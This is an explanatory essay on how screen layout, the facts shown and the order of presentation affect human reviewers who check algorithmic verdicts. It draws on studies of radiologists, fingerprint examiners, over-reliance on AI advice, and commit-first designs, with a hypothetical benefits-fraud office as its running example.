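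The researchers always showed the radiologists the X-ray, and varied whether they also showed them the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an algorithm called CheXpert, used only the X-ray to estimate the probability of each condition. A history can help explain an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray is often pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

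Five experienced chest specialists supplied the standard for comparison. The researchers averaged the specialists' probabilities for each condition and counted the condition as present if the average was above 50%. They then measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from that answer.

The clinical history reduced the average distance by 4.0%. The AI's predictions led to no significant improvement, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The history's effect did not differ detectably when radiologists also had the AI's predictions.

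The history helped only a little, reducing the average distance of about 22 percentage points by 4%, or less than one point. The specialists who set the standard had also read the histories, which gave an advantage to radiologists who saw them. Agarwal and colleagues published a first version of the study in 2023, but the algorithm dates from 2019, so the results may not hold for newer systems.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their answers were 18.3% closer to the AI's than when they couldn't. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

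To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines information correctly, using this model:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own information)

An ideal reader gives both sources full weight (b = d = 1) but counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

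Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, that prediction would multiply the odds by about 2.4. A radiologist has seen the same faint shadow on the same X-ray and put the chance at 20%. If the shadow is all that the AI has found, its prediction adds no new information and she should stay at 20%. If she treats the AI as an independent source and gives it full weight, she moves to about 38%. If she underweights it, giving it a weight of 0.26 and her own view full weight, she moves to about 24%, which is still too high.

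Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists who made this mistake would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, and the AI's predictions did make radiologists less accurate in those cases. They conclude that it would usually be better to leave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's prediction. They also calculate that radiologists would do much better with the AI if they could combine the two sources correctly, but the experiment didn't test whether training would teach them this.

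The officer at the benefits office could make the same mistake with the shared bank account, because the algorithm already used it to reach its score and she sees it again in the bank statements. The sisters' letter is more like a patient's history, because it was not part of the algorithm's input.

### Facts that belong to another question

Some facts matter to a case but not to the question the reviewer has to answer. Forensic scientists call them task-irrelevant. A suspect's confession may be strong evidence of guilt, but it doesn't change the ridges in a fingerprint. If the confession makes an examiner more likely to report a match, the court will count it twice, once directly and once through the examiner's report.

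In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron tested how a misleading background story affects fingerprint examiners. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to match in real casework years earlier. The examiners didn't recognise the prints, and a colleague told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Four of the five no longer reported a match.

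The experiment had only five participants and no comparison group that judged the old prints again without the story. Examiners sometimes change their minds even without such a story. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, 2013) cites research in which the same examiner found different numbers of ridge details in the same mark on different occasions.

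Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues ran a larger test of an earlier step, in which an examiner decides whether a mark from a crime scene is clear enough to use. Their 24 examiners believed they were doing ordinary casework. They judged some marks alone and others beside a print from a known finger, which came from the same source half the time. Four other examiners had already graded the marks. For those they had graded as borderline, the results were:

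| | Alone | Beside a matching print | Beside a non-matching print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 32.5% | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| Questionable | 19.8% | 41.9% | 10.4% |
| Unsuitable | 47.7% | 37.1% | 32.3% |

The non-matching print also affected how examiners judged marks that all four graders had called unsuitable. They treated 12.9% of these marks as suitable when shown beside a non-matching print, compared with 2.4% when shown alone. The effects were largest for borderline marks, where the mark itself gave examiners the least information.

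These figures don't prove that the second print misled anyone. When examiners saw two prints, the researchers didn't ask whether the mark was suitable, but counted anyone who answered "match" or "non-match" as having found it suitable. A blurred mark may be too poor to identify a finger but good enough to rule out one with an obviously different pattern. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues acknowledge this but also warn that examiners may have mistaken smudges for real differences, and their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

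In a second experiment, a line above each mark gave another examiner's supposed opinion. When it read "Unsuitable" instead of "Suitable", examiners rejected 23.0% of the marks that most graders had found suitable, up from 16.5%. The word "Suitable" didn't make them accept more marks. A negative note from a colleague may therefore influence a reviewer more than a positive one, although the experiment had no version without a note.

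Strong context doesn't always override the evidence. In one study, researchers emailed each of 24 examiners a pair of prints, said that they came from a major case and added that another examiner had already identified them. The quality of the marks ranged from borderline to very poor. Each pair did come from the same finger, but only two examiners reported a match, both for borderline marks. The study had only eight examiners for each grade of mark and no comparison group that was told nothing about the case, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

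Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question. Examiners need the known finger's print to decide whose mark it is, but seeing it may distort their decision about whether the mark is clear enough to use. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues recommend that examiners assess the mark before they see the print. The next section considers this approach.

### One case or several

Other cases can also serve as context. An officer who sees a single claim with a rent of £900 may not know whether that is high. If the screen also shows the rents of ten similar flats nearby, she can compare it with them.

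People may find it easier to say which of two things is larger than to estimate the size of either, according to research cited in *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites evidence that even experts' judgements of single cases vary. When pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples at different times, the correlation between their assessments was only 0.61.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether comparisons and algorithms could make people more consistent with one another. Their 643 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways:

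- one apartment at a time
- one at a time, with a price suggested by an algorithm
- in random pairs
- in pairs that the participant had ranked differently from most people
- in the same kind of pairs, with a notice about the disagreement

People who received suggested prices or saw the specially chosen pairs changed more estimates than people who reviewed one apartment at a time without help. Their final estimates were also more accurate and closer to one another's. Suggested prices had the larger effect, but an algorithm needs true prices to learn to make suggestions, whereas choosing the pairs requires only other people's comparisons. The notice made no significant difference, so seeing the two apartments together was apparently enough to make people reconsider.

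A benefits office could use the same method without telling officers what to decide. If an officer suspended one claim with a shared account and cleared another, the office could show her both on screen and ask whether she meant to treat them differently. She might have had a good reason, such as the sisters' letter.

Greater consistency isn't always an improvement. If most officers wrongly treat shared accounts as proof of fraud, a tool that flags disagreement with the majority will flag the decisions of the officer who got it right. Estimates became more accurate in the apartment experiment, but such gains depend on the majority being reasonably accurate.

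Comparison cases can also mislead. Showing the officer three past frauds involving shared accounts, and none of the honest claims with the same feature, makes fraud look more common among such claims than it is. A fairer screen would show a random sample of past claims with shared accounts, along with their outcomes. If 10 of 100 such claims were fraudulent, a sample of three might well include no fraud, so the screen should also give the count.

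### A test for each fact

An office can decide which facts to show by asking three things about each one. Does it bear on the question that the reviewer has to answer? Does the algorithm already use it? Would it sway a reviewer who ought to ignore it? On the benefits screen, the answers might be:

| Fact | Relevant? | Already in the score? | Likely to sway unduly? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
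| 18 of the last 116 flagged claims were fraudulent | Yes | Only if the score is a tested probability | Yes, if scores vary widely | Show it as counts, by range of score |
| A letter explains the shared account | Yes | No | No | Show it prominently |
| The account appears on another claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she counts it twice | Show it once, as a reason for the score |
| A colleague found the rent "a bit high" | Slightly | No | Yes | Hold it back until she has formed a view |
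| The claimant's photograph | No | No | Yes | Leave it out |

It can be hard to tell whether a background fact is relevant, because an officer may have several questions to answer. A previous fraud conviction might be relevant to whether a claim deserves a closer look, but it can't establish whether a tenancy agreement is genuine. If the officer assesses the agreement as a separate step, the screen can leave out the conviction during that step.

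The office can answer the second question from the algorithm's list of inputs. It should also look for facts that enter indirectly. For example, an algorithm may not use a claimant's nationality but may use a postcode or type of identity document closely related to nationality.

To answer the third question, the office could show a fact to half its officers, hide it from the rest, and compare their decisions on the same seeded cases. Many of these cases should be borderline, since the fingerprint experiment found the largest effects there. The office should remove any irrelevant fact that changes decisions. Removing an irrelevant fact that has no effect still saves reading time and reduces the risk of diluting better evidence.

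Labelling a fact as "already in the score" may not stop officers from counting it twice. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output and tested their understanding of the instructions. The radiologists still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading of the same image. An office might do better to give the officer a narrower task, such as looking for anything in the documents that would explain the shared account, and to combine her answer with the score by a fixed rule. The office would need to test this too, because officers may answer differently once they know how the rule uses their answers.

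## Do layout, format and buttons affect what reviewers notice?

Two screens can contain the same facts and still lead an officer to notice different ones. On the invented benefits screen, one of the algorithm's reasons is that the claimant's declared earnings are low for her occupation. The payroll record that could confirm those earnings is in the "Documents" tab. To compare the two, the officer has to remember the declared figure, open the tab and find the payroll figure.

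### What to put together and what to keep apart

In *Proximity compatibility principle*, Wickens and Carswell argue that a display should group information that people use for the same task or mental operation. In *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, Andre and Wickens (1989) say the principle also means that someone who needs a single value does better when it stands apart from the rest.

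Closeness here also includes similarity, such as when two readings share a colour or are both numbers instead of a number and a bar. A designer can also bring readings closer by combining them in one object, as in the cockpit instrument whose moving horizon shows both the pitch and the bank of an aircraft.

By this principle, the declared earnings and the payroll record belong side by side and in the same units. If the claim form gives £310 a week and the payroll record gives £1,343 a month, the incomes are the same, but a hurried officer could think they differ. The screen could convert both to monthly figures and show the difference.

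An officer deciding whether the tenancy agreement is genuine is judging one document, and a red score of 87 above it doesn't help her and may even interfere. Andre and Wickens describe an experiment by Eriksen and Eriksen in which people moved a lever left or right according to a letter in the centre of a display. Neighbouring letters that called for the opposite movement slowed people down, especially when those letters were closer. The officer reads a document for minutes, so a result about split-second reactions is only weak evidence of how a red score might affect her.

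Andre and Wickens tested the principle in three experiments with flight indicators. Participants either predicted how likely the aircraft was to stall, which meant combining several indicators, or recalled the value of one. The researchers varied the colours of the indicators and the distances between them. Colour had the predicted effects, but distance didn't. Performance in both tasks depended most on how close the relevant indicators were to irrelevant ones. An office may therefore gain little by moving the payroll record next to the declared earnings if it leaves both among twenty other figures.

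These participants could see every indicator at once, but the officer has to open a tab to see the payroll record. In Kupfer and colleagues' recruitment experiment, people opened few of the chatbot transcripts that were one level below the profiles. Putting the two figures side by side may help mainly by making sure the officer sees the second one.

### Tables, graphs and chatbots

Cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991, holds that people solve problems better when the form of the information matches the thinking that the task requires. For example, a table suits an officer who wants to know what a claimant earned in June, while a graph makes it easier to see whether the claimant's earnings fell before the rent arrears began. With the wrong form, the officer has to translate the information before using it, which takes effort and may cause mistakes.

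The comparison of a chatbot and a dashboard by Figliè and colleagues shows how hard it is to apply this theory. Both groups of managers had the same simulated factory data. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, a comparison that should suit a chart. The other two were analytical tasks, which the theory associates with words and numbers. The estimated averages were:

| Task | Accuracy score, chatbot | Accuracy score, dashboard | Seconds, chatbot | Seconds, dashboard |
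|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 | 118 |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 | 339 |

The chatbot outperformed the dashboard on the task that should have suited a chart, but lost that lead on tasks better suited to text. Figliè and colleagues suggest that asking a question was simpler than learning to use a dashboard. As the tasks became harder, chatbot users had to remember and check earlier answers, while dashboard users could see several facts at once.

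Chatbot users were clearly faster than dashboard users on the easiest task, but the paper's analyses give conflicting results on whether they were also significantly more accurate. The differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may have caught up through practice.

Chatbot users still reported less mental effort than dashboard users on the hardest task, though both groups earned only about half of the available points. Chatbot users were no more willing to act on the system's information alone, but they were more willing to rely on it after checking it with another tool. This was the only one of three questions about reliance to show a difference.

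### When the format changes the judgement

Format can also affect decisions that have no right answer. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked online participants which facts an algorithm should use to predict whether someone would reoffend or fail to repay a loan. Some saw the data as a scatterplot with a dot for each person, and others read a written summary. The analysis covered 75 participants, who each judged ten combinations of facts.

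Overall, people were more likely to include a fact when they read it in text, but the effect depended on the kind of fact. In the loan scenario, the paper's statistical model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of including the loan amount but cut the odds of including the applicant's age by more than half. In the reoffending scenario, text more than quadrupled the odds of including previous convictions and made little difference to the odds of including age.

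The experiment can't show which format led to fairer choices. The amount of detail also changed with the format, because the text summarised the data for three groups while the scatterplot showed individual points. Several participants said they had trouble reading the scatterplots, and those who saw scatterplots split by outcome were the least confident. If a benefits office asked a panel of citizens whether its algorithm should use a claimant's age, the panel's answer could depend partly on the chart it was shown.

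### Showing what has to add up

Vicente and Rasmussen developed ecological interface design for complex technical systems such as power plants. The designer first works out which constraints the system must obey, then displays them so that an operator can see when one is violated. In a water tank, for example, the inflow minus the outflow must equal the change in the amount of water. If a display shows all three, the operator can see when they don't agree and infer that the tank has a leak or a sensor is faulty, even if no alarm has sounded.

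Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996) tested this approach in a six-month experiment in which participants ran a simulated plant that heated and supplied water. Some used a display that included constraints of this kind, and others used a conventional diagram of the equipment. Average completion times hardly differed, but people with the conventional display occasionally took up to twice as long as usual. The ecological display seems to have helped more by preventing occasional slow runs than by speeding up ordinary ones. Very few people took part, and by the end they knew the system far better than a new officer knows a claim.

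A similar rule applies to a bank account, where the opening balance plus money in minus money out must equal the closing balance. Suppose the claimant earns £1,100 a month and receives a £600 housing allowance. If £2,900 leaves her account each month and the balance stays level, another £1,200 must be coming in. A simple diagram could show this gap without the fraud algorithm.

The gap doesn't prove fraud, but the officer can now ask precisely who pays in the £1,200. In the sisters' case, the officer can find the answer in the letter in the file: the money is the other sister's pay and allowance.

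Using the method here extrapolates from industrial plants. Physical laws govern a tank, but no equation determines whether two people live as a couple or whether a landlord signed an agreement. A forged bank statement can also add up correctly. The method suits the parts of a case that follow strict rules, such as balances, dates and limits on an award.

### A short list or the whole page with highlights

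An algorithm can show reviewers only what it has flagged, or show everything and highlight the flagged items. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) compared these two designs in a study of 16 people who trained machine learning models at a large technology company. Each participant imagined being a consultant checking two models that rated employees' performance.

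A detection tool compared how well each model worked for different groups. It might show, for instance, that a model recognised none of the high performers among Hispanic men, but 85% of those among everyone else. The tool flagged 12 such measures for each model. One screen listed only those 12, and participants could click a group's name to see the rest. The other showed all the measures and highlighted the same 12 in pale yellow. Participants had up to ten minutes with each screen to mark whatever they thought deserved further investigation.

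| Average per participant | List of flagged measures | All measures, flagged ones highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures chosen | 8.19 | 7.31 |
| Unflagged measures chosen | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| Share of choices that the tool had flagged | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| Minutes taken | 6.58 | 7.73 |

People chose four times as many unflagged measures when they could see those measures without clicking, even though the researchers had told them how to open the hidden ones. The differences in time and in the number of flagged measures chosen could be due to chance.

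Participants had sensible reasons for going beyond the flags. One noticed low accuracy for a group with few examples in the training data. Another looked for the most harmful errors, such as wrongly rating an employee as below standard. A statistical test for differences between groups doesn't account for that harm.

The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show whether people who chose more unflagged measures found more real problems. The number of unflagged choices also varied widely, so a few thorough people may account for much of the average. The result is still relevant to omission errors, such as missing the expired tenancy agreement that the algorithm's three reasons leave out.

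Law and colleagues recommend highlights when there is little to read and a missed problem would be serious, and a list when there is a lot to read and completeness matters less. A fraud file is often long, and a missed letter can cost someone her rent money. Their advice doesn't cover that combination. An office could show a short page in full, such as the claim form and an index of documents, with the flagged items highlighted, and put only the documents themselves behind links.

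### Red boxes and "high risk"

Colour draws attention to things and also groups them. If the benefits screen prints the score, the shared account number and a late rent payment in red, the officer may read them as related, though the late payment has nothing to do with the score. The flight experiments support this concern. They didn't test whether red makes people more suspicious than grey, and neither did Law and colleagues, who used one highlight colour throughout. That a large red score makes officers harsher is therefore a plausible inference, not a finding from these studies.

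Some of the direct evidence on labels comes from Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues, whose fingerprint examiners rejected usable marks more often when they saw the word "Unsuitable". But the examiners took the word for another examiner's opinion, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the word itself from respect for a colleague.

An office can check whether a label is true without running an experiment. In the earlier example, only 18 of 116 flagged claims were fraudulent, so a screen that printed "Likely fraud" on every flag would be wrong 98 times. "High risk" is easier to defend, because a 16% chance is high compared with the 2% among all claims, but an officer can't tell from it whether the office means 16% or 90%. "Selected for checking" describes what has happened, and the officer can decide for herself whether the claim is fraudulent.

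### Preselected answers and unequal effort

A screen can make one decision easier than the other, for example if "Suspend payment" is already ticked when the officer opens the case. Much of the concern about this comes from research on defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. In a 2003 online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when there was no default.

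People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, or because they take it as advice. The second reason matters more on a review screen, where the ticked box repeats the algorithm's verdict. But the effect may not be the same size there as in Johnson and Goldstein's study. Their participants answered one hypothetical question, whereas an officer makes the same kind of decision dozens of times a day and is accountable for it.

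"Override" also takes more effort than suspending a payment, because it requires a written reason. Suppose each reason takes three minutes to write. If flags are right as rarely as in the earlier example, about 29 of the officer's 34 claims are honest, and she would spend 87 minutes writing reasons to clear those claims. She could suspend all 34 payments in a minute or two.

The extra work should raise the officer's criterion for objecting without improving her sensitivity, but this is a prediction. None of the experiments on reviewers described so far varied only the effort of objecting.

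Asking officers to explain overrides discourages careless ones, which is useful when the algorithm is usually right, and can help the office learn where the algorithm fails. But an office that collects reasons only for overrides learns nothing about why officers approved wrong verdicts. It could ask for the same small task whether officers approve or override, such as selecting the document that decided the claim. If that took 20 seconds per claim, it would add about 11 minutes to a queue of 34. The office could also require more work to suspend a payment than to continue it, since a suspension can cause someone to lose their home.

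### What people who supervise an AI ask for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work in computer science or psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, and later described this as inefficient and frustrating.

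They then worked in groups of three to design a better screen on paper. They wanted confidence scores, highlights on the passages that had earned points, and filters for unusual answers or students close to failing. One group added a chatbot with a human-like name, and another added a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared.

Some of these requests conflict with what experiments have found. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, showing the system's verdict together with its confidence made people less accurate when the system was wrong. One workshop participant wanted to start with the marks in which the AI had least confidence, which would help only if the AI tended to be less confident in its wrong marks. A friendly chatbot might make the work more pleasant, but Figliè and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from a plainer one.

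Two of the four groups of participants left out "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual answers and provided a single button to finish the whole task, because they felt that deciding on every answer drew them back into marking. But with their design, every mark that the reviewer doesn't change stands by default, including those she never read. That may be more honest than 82 quick clicks on "accept", provided the system records which answers she opened.

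Whatever the buttons look like, two reviewers with the same screen could find different errors because they care about different ones. One participant had looked for answers with undeserved full marks because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another preferred to look for students whom the AI had marked too harshly. An office that wants reviewers to check for both kinds of error would have to say so in its instructions.

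Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the work and what they wanted from it, but didn't measure whether the paper designs would help anyone find more wrong marks. Preferences matter, since a bored or frustrated reviewer may stop trying, but they can be a poor guide to performance. In the experiment with the lists and highlights, eight people preferred the list and seven the highlights, though the list led them to choose far fewer of the measures the tool had missed. A university could test the designs with its own markers by building two of the proposed screens, planting the same wrong marks in both, and counting how many the markers correct with each.

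## Should the reviewer judge before seeing the verdict?

An office can keep every fact on the benefits screen and still change the order in which the officer meets them. It has at least four choices:

| Sequence | What the officer does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Reads "Likely fraud", then opens the documents | She looks for fraud and stops when she finds something odd |
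| Verdict with evidence | Sees the score beside the bank statements and the letter | She reads the score first anyway, because it is shorter |
| Own judgement first | Reads the documents, records a decision, then sees the score and can change her mind | She defends her first decision, or enters one without thinking |
| Verdict on request | Reads the documents and asks for the score if she wants it | She doesn't ask when she is confident but wrong |

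In a commit-first design, the reviewer records her own judgement before the screen shows her the algorithm's verdict. She can still use the verdict before her decision takes effect, which she could not do if the screen withheld it altogether.

### The belief-adjustment model

In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of how people revise a belief as evidence arrives. The belief is a number between 0 and 1. In the version for evaluating a claim, each item supports or opposes the claim with a strength between 0 and 1. In its simplest form:

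after support: new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × strength

after opposition: new belief = old belief − old belief × strength

Opposing evidence reduces a belief by a share of its current strength, so it weakens a strong belief more than a weak one. A weak belief rises more than a strong one after supporting evidence, because that evidence closes a share of the gap between the belief and certainty.

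Suppose the officer starts with a 0.5 degree of belief that a claim is fraudulent. The algorithm's verdict is evidence for fraud with a strength of 0.6, and the sisters' letter is evidence against it with the same strength.

Verdict, then letter: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32

Letter, then verdict: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

Under Bayes' rule, two independent items of equal and opposite weight would leave her at 0.5 in either order. Here the order makes a difference of 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6. In this form of the model, the difference for two opposing items is the product of their strengths, whatever the starting belief. Two opposing items with strengths of 0.1 would produce a difference of only 0.01. Items that point the same way give the same result in either order.

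The later item wins in this example, but the model doesn't always favour late evidence. When the items conflict, its predictions depend on how many there are, how complex they are and when the person gives a judgement:

| When the person judges | Few items | Many items |
|---|---|---|
| After every item | Late evidence dominates | Early evidence dominates |
| Once at the end, with simple items | Early evidence dominates | Early evidence dominates |
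| Once at the end, with complex items | Late evidence dominates | Early evidence dominates |

Someone who judges once at the end starts from the first item and makes a single adjustment for the rest. If the items are complex, she can't hold them all in mind, so she updates her belief as she goes. In a long series, she responds less and less to each new item.

These predictions imply that commit-first design would not stop an officer from leaning towards the verdict. An officer who reads the verdict, then a short and simple file, and then decides would lean towards the verdict because it came early. If she commits first, she makes one judgement before the verdict and another after it, so she would lean towards the verdict because it came late. In the example, she would record a belief in fraud of 0.2 and then raise it to 0.68. Commit-first design can protect her only if recording a judgement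 does something that the model leaves out, such as making her read the file properly or giving her a reason to defend her view.

### How strongly an algorithm's answer pulls

Rosbach and colleagues asked pathology experts to estimate percentages of tumour cells and measured how much the AI influenced their estimates. They used a version of weight of advice that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the expert's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. The mean was 0.51 overall, 0.48 when experts had no time limit and 0.54 when they had a 10-second countdown. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

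The researchers also checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. Experts switched sides to match the AI 67 times, which made 29 answers right and 38 wrong. Time pressure didn't change how often they gave up a right answer (19 cases with the countdown and 19 without), but it made those mistakes larger. The average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

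The figure of 0.51 may overstate how much the AI influenced the experts. They had made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so the measure also includes ordinary inconsistency in their judgments. An expert who wrote 40% the first time, ignored the AI's 50% and happened to write 45% the second time would score 0.5. The measure also counts movement away from the advice. The AI's estimate was on the screen throughout the second round, so we can't tell from this experiment whether experts would have done better by committing to an answer just before seeing it.

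In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did vary the order, though in online shopping. They asked 278 people in the United States to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants began with the seller's description. Some then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and others read the reviews before the summary. After each stage, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The summary and the reviews were each positive or negative, and they conflicted half the time.

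According to the paper's statistical model, the AI summary shifted people's feelings about a product towards the summary's sentiment by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and by 0.39 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones, especially when they came first.

The reviews' influence fits the belief-adjustment model surprisingly well. In the benefits example, an item moves belief by 0.3 if it comes first. If it comes second, it moves belief by 0.48 when it conflicts with the first item and by 0.12 when it agrees, so the average is also 0.3. The AI summaries' influence doesn't fit, because people who had already read the reviews largely discounted the summaries. That could be sensible, since a summary may add little to the reviews it is based on. The model includes the order and strength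 of the evidence, but not whether one item repeats another.

On the benefits screen, the verdict is like the summary and the documents are like the reviews. If the comparison holds, an office that wants to reduce the verdict's influence should show the documents first. But there is no correct amount to like a dog leash, so the experiment can't show that anyone judged better. Wang and colleagues also rewrote real summaries to make them more one-sided than usual, and they didn't test showing the summary and the reviews on the same page.

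Participants often misjudged what had influenced them. The AI summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. An officer who believes the score didn't sway her may therefore be wrong. A commit-first screen would give the office a record of what she thought before she saw the score.

### Early experiments on committing first

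*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports one of the larger experiments, which compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's predictions. Green and Chen asked 1,156 online participants how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial, and asked 732 how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases. Some had no help, some saw the algorithm's prediction from the start, and some made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again.

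The score for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its prediction from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first: initial answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People who predicted first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
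| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People who predicted first had the best final scores of any group, but they beat those who saw the algorithm's prediction from the start by only 0.03 standard deviations in predictions about defendants and 0.05 in predictions about borrowers. Another group saw an answer box already filled in with the algorithm's prediction. Its scores didn't differ significantly from those of people who saw the prediction but had to enter their own answer.

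Most of the benefit of predicting first appeared before people saw the algorithm's prediction for that case. For defendants, their initial answers scored 0.022 better than those of people without the algorithm, and their final answers scored 0.032 better. For borrowers, the gains were 0.042 and 0.056. Green and Chen suggest that people learned from the predictions they had seen on earlier cases. People in another group, who also learned what had really happened in each case, scored lower than those who saw only the prediction, because they began to answer 0% or 100% too often.

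These participants had a lot to learn. Without the algorithm, they scored 0.75 when assessing defendants, the same score as someone who answered 50% every time. Experienced reviewers might gain less.

Predicting first also reduced a racial disparity. Relative to the algorithm's predictions, people who saw them from the start rated Black defendants 2.3 percentage points riskier than white defendants. The gap was 0.6 points among people who predicted first. But they were no better at knowing when to rely on the algorithm. In both tasks, they gave its prediction no more weight when it was more accurate.

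In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether cognitive forcing functions, which push people to think before they accept an AI's answer, reduce over-reliance. One made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another showed it only on request, and a third made them wait for it. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), the forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

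In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that judging first had drawbacks among professionals. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays, with an AI's help either from the start or after a provisional answer. Radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

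### Advice before or after, against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic puzzles by choosing medicines for sick aliens. They scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for one that worked less well and 0 for a wrong one. The AI averaged 0.70 on this scale. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with on-screen timers and some without. Over-reliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or second-best suggestions that people repeated.

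| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, the differences between the two sequences could easily be due to chance. With timers, people who answered first were significantly slower and relied less on bad advice, but their scores weren't significantly higher. The AI gave a wrong or second-best answer on 40% of puzzles, so a fall of 15 percentage points in over-reliance affects only about 6% of all puzzles. Solving all of those would have raised the average score by only a few points.

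The effect of order also varied between people. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who relied heavily on bad advice and those who didn't. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who relied heavily on it scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

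Time pressure also had a lasting effect. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. After a timed block, they kept working quickly in the untimed ones. Officers who get extra time for difficult claims may therefore still hurry if the rest of their day is rushed.

Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and others on people who answered before they saw an AI's advice. These people usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it, but having less time for the first judgement had no consistent effect. A commit-first screen that gives the officer little time after revealing the verdict may therefore leave her with her first answer by default.

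### Where the results agree

The early experiments show a more consistent effect on reliance than on accuracy. People who commit to a judgment first often follow bad advice less, but the experiments have not consistently shown that they become better at telling good advice from bad. The radiologists seem to have changed their response criterion more than their sensitivity. Green and Chen's participants became more accurate partly by learning from the algorithm. Across the presentations tested, scores were higher where people matched the algorithm's prediction more often, so greater independence is unlikely to explain the gain.

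Later work is also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing was more helpful to people who do enjoy it. If both results hold, commit-first design is least helpful to reviewers who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, even though they may need it most.

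*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared forcing designs in tasks where participants checked AI-generated plans and drafts for errors. Few differences in over-reliance between the designs were significant. A design that drew attention to the plan's assumptions appeared to improve accuracy, but the improvement was not uniform once the analysis accounted for differences between participants.

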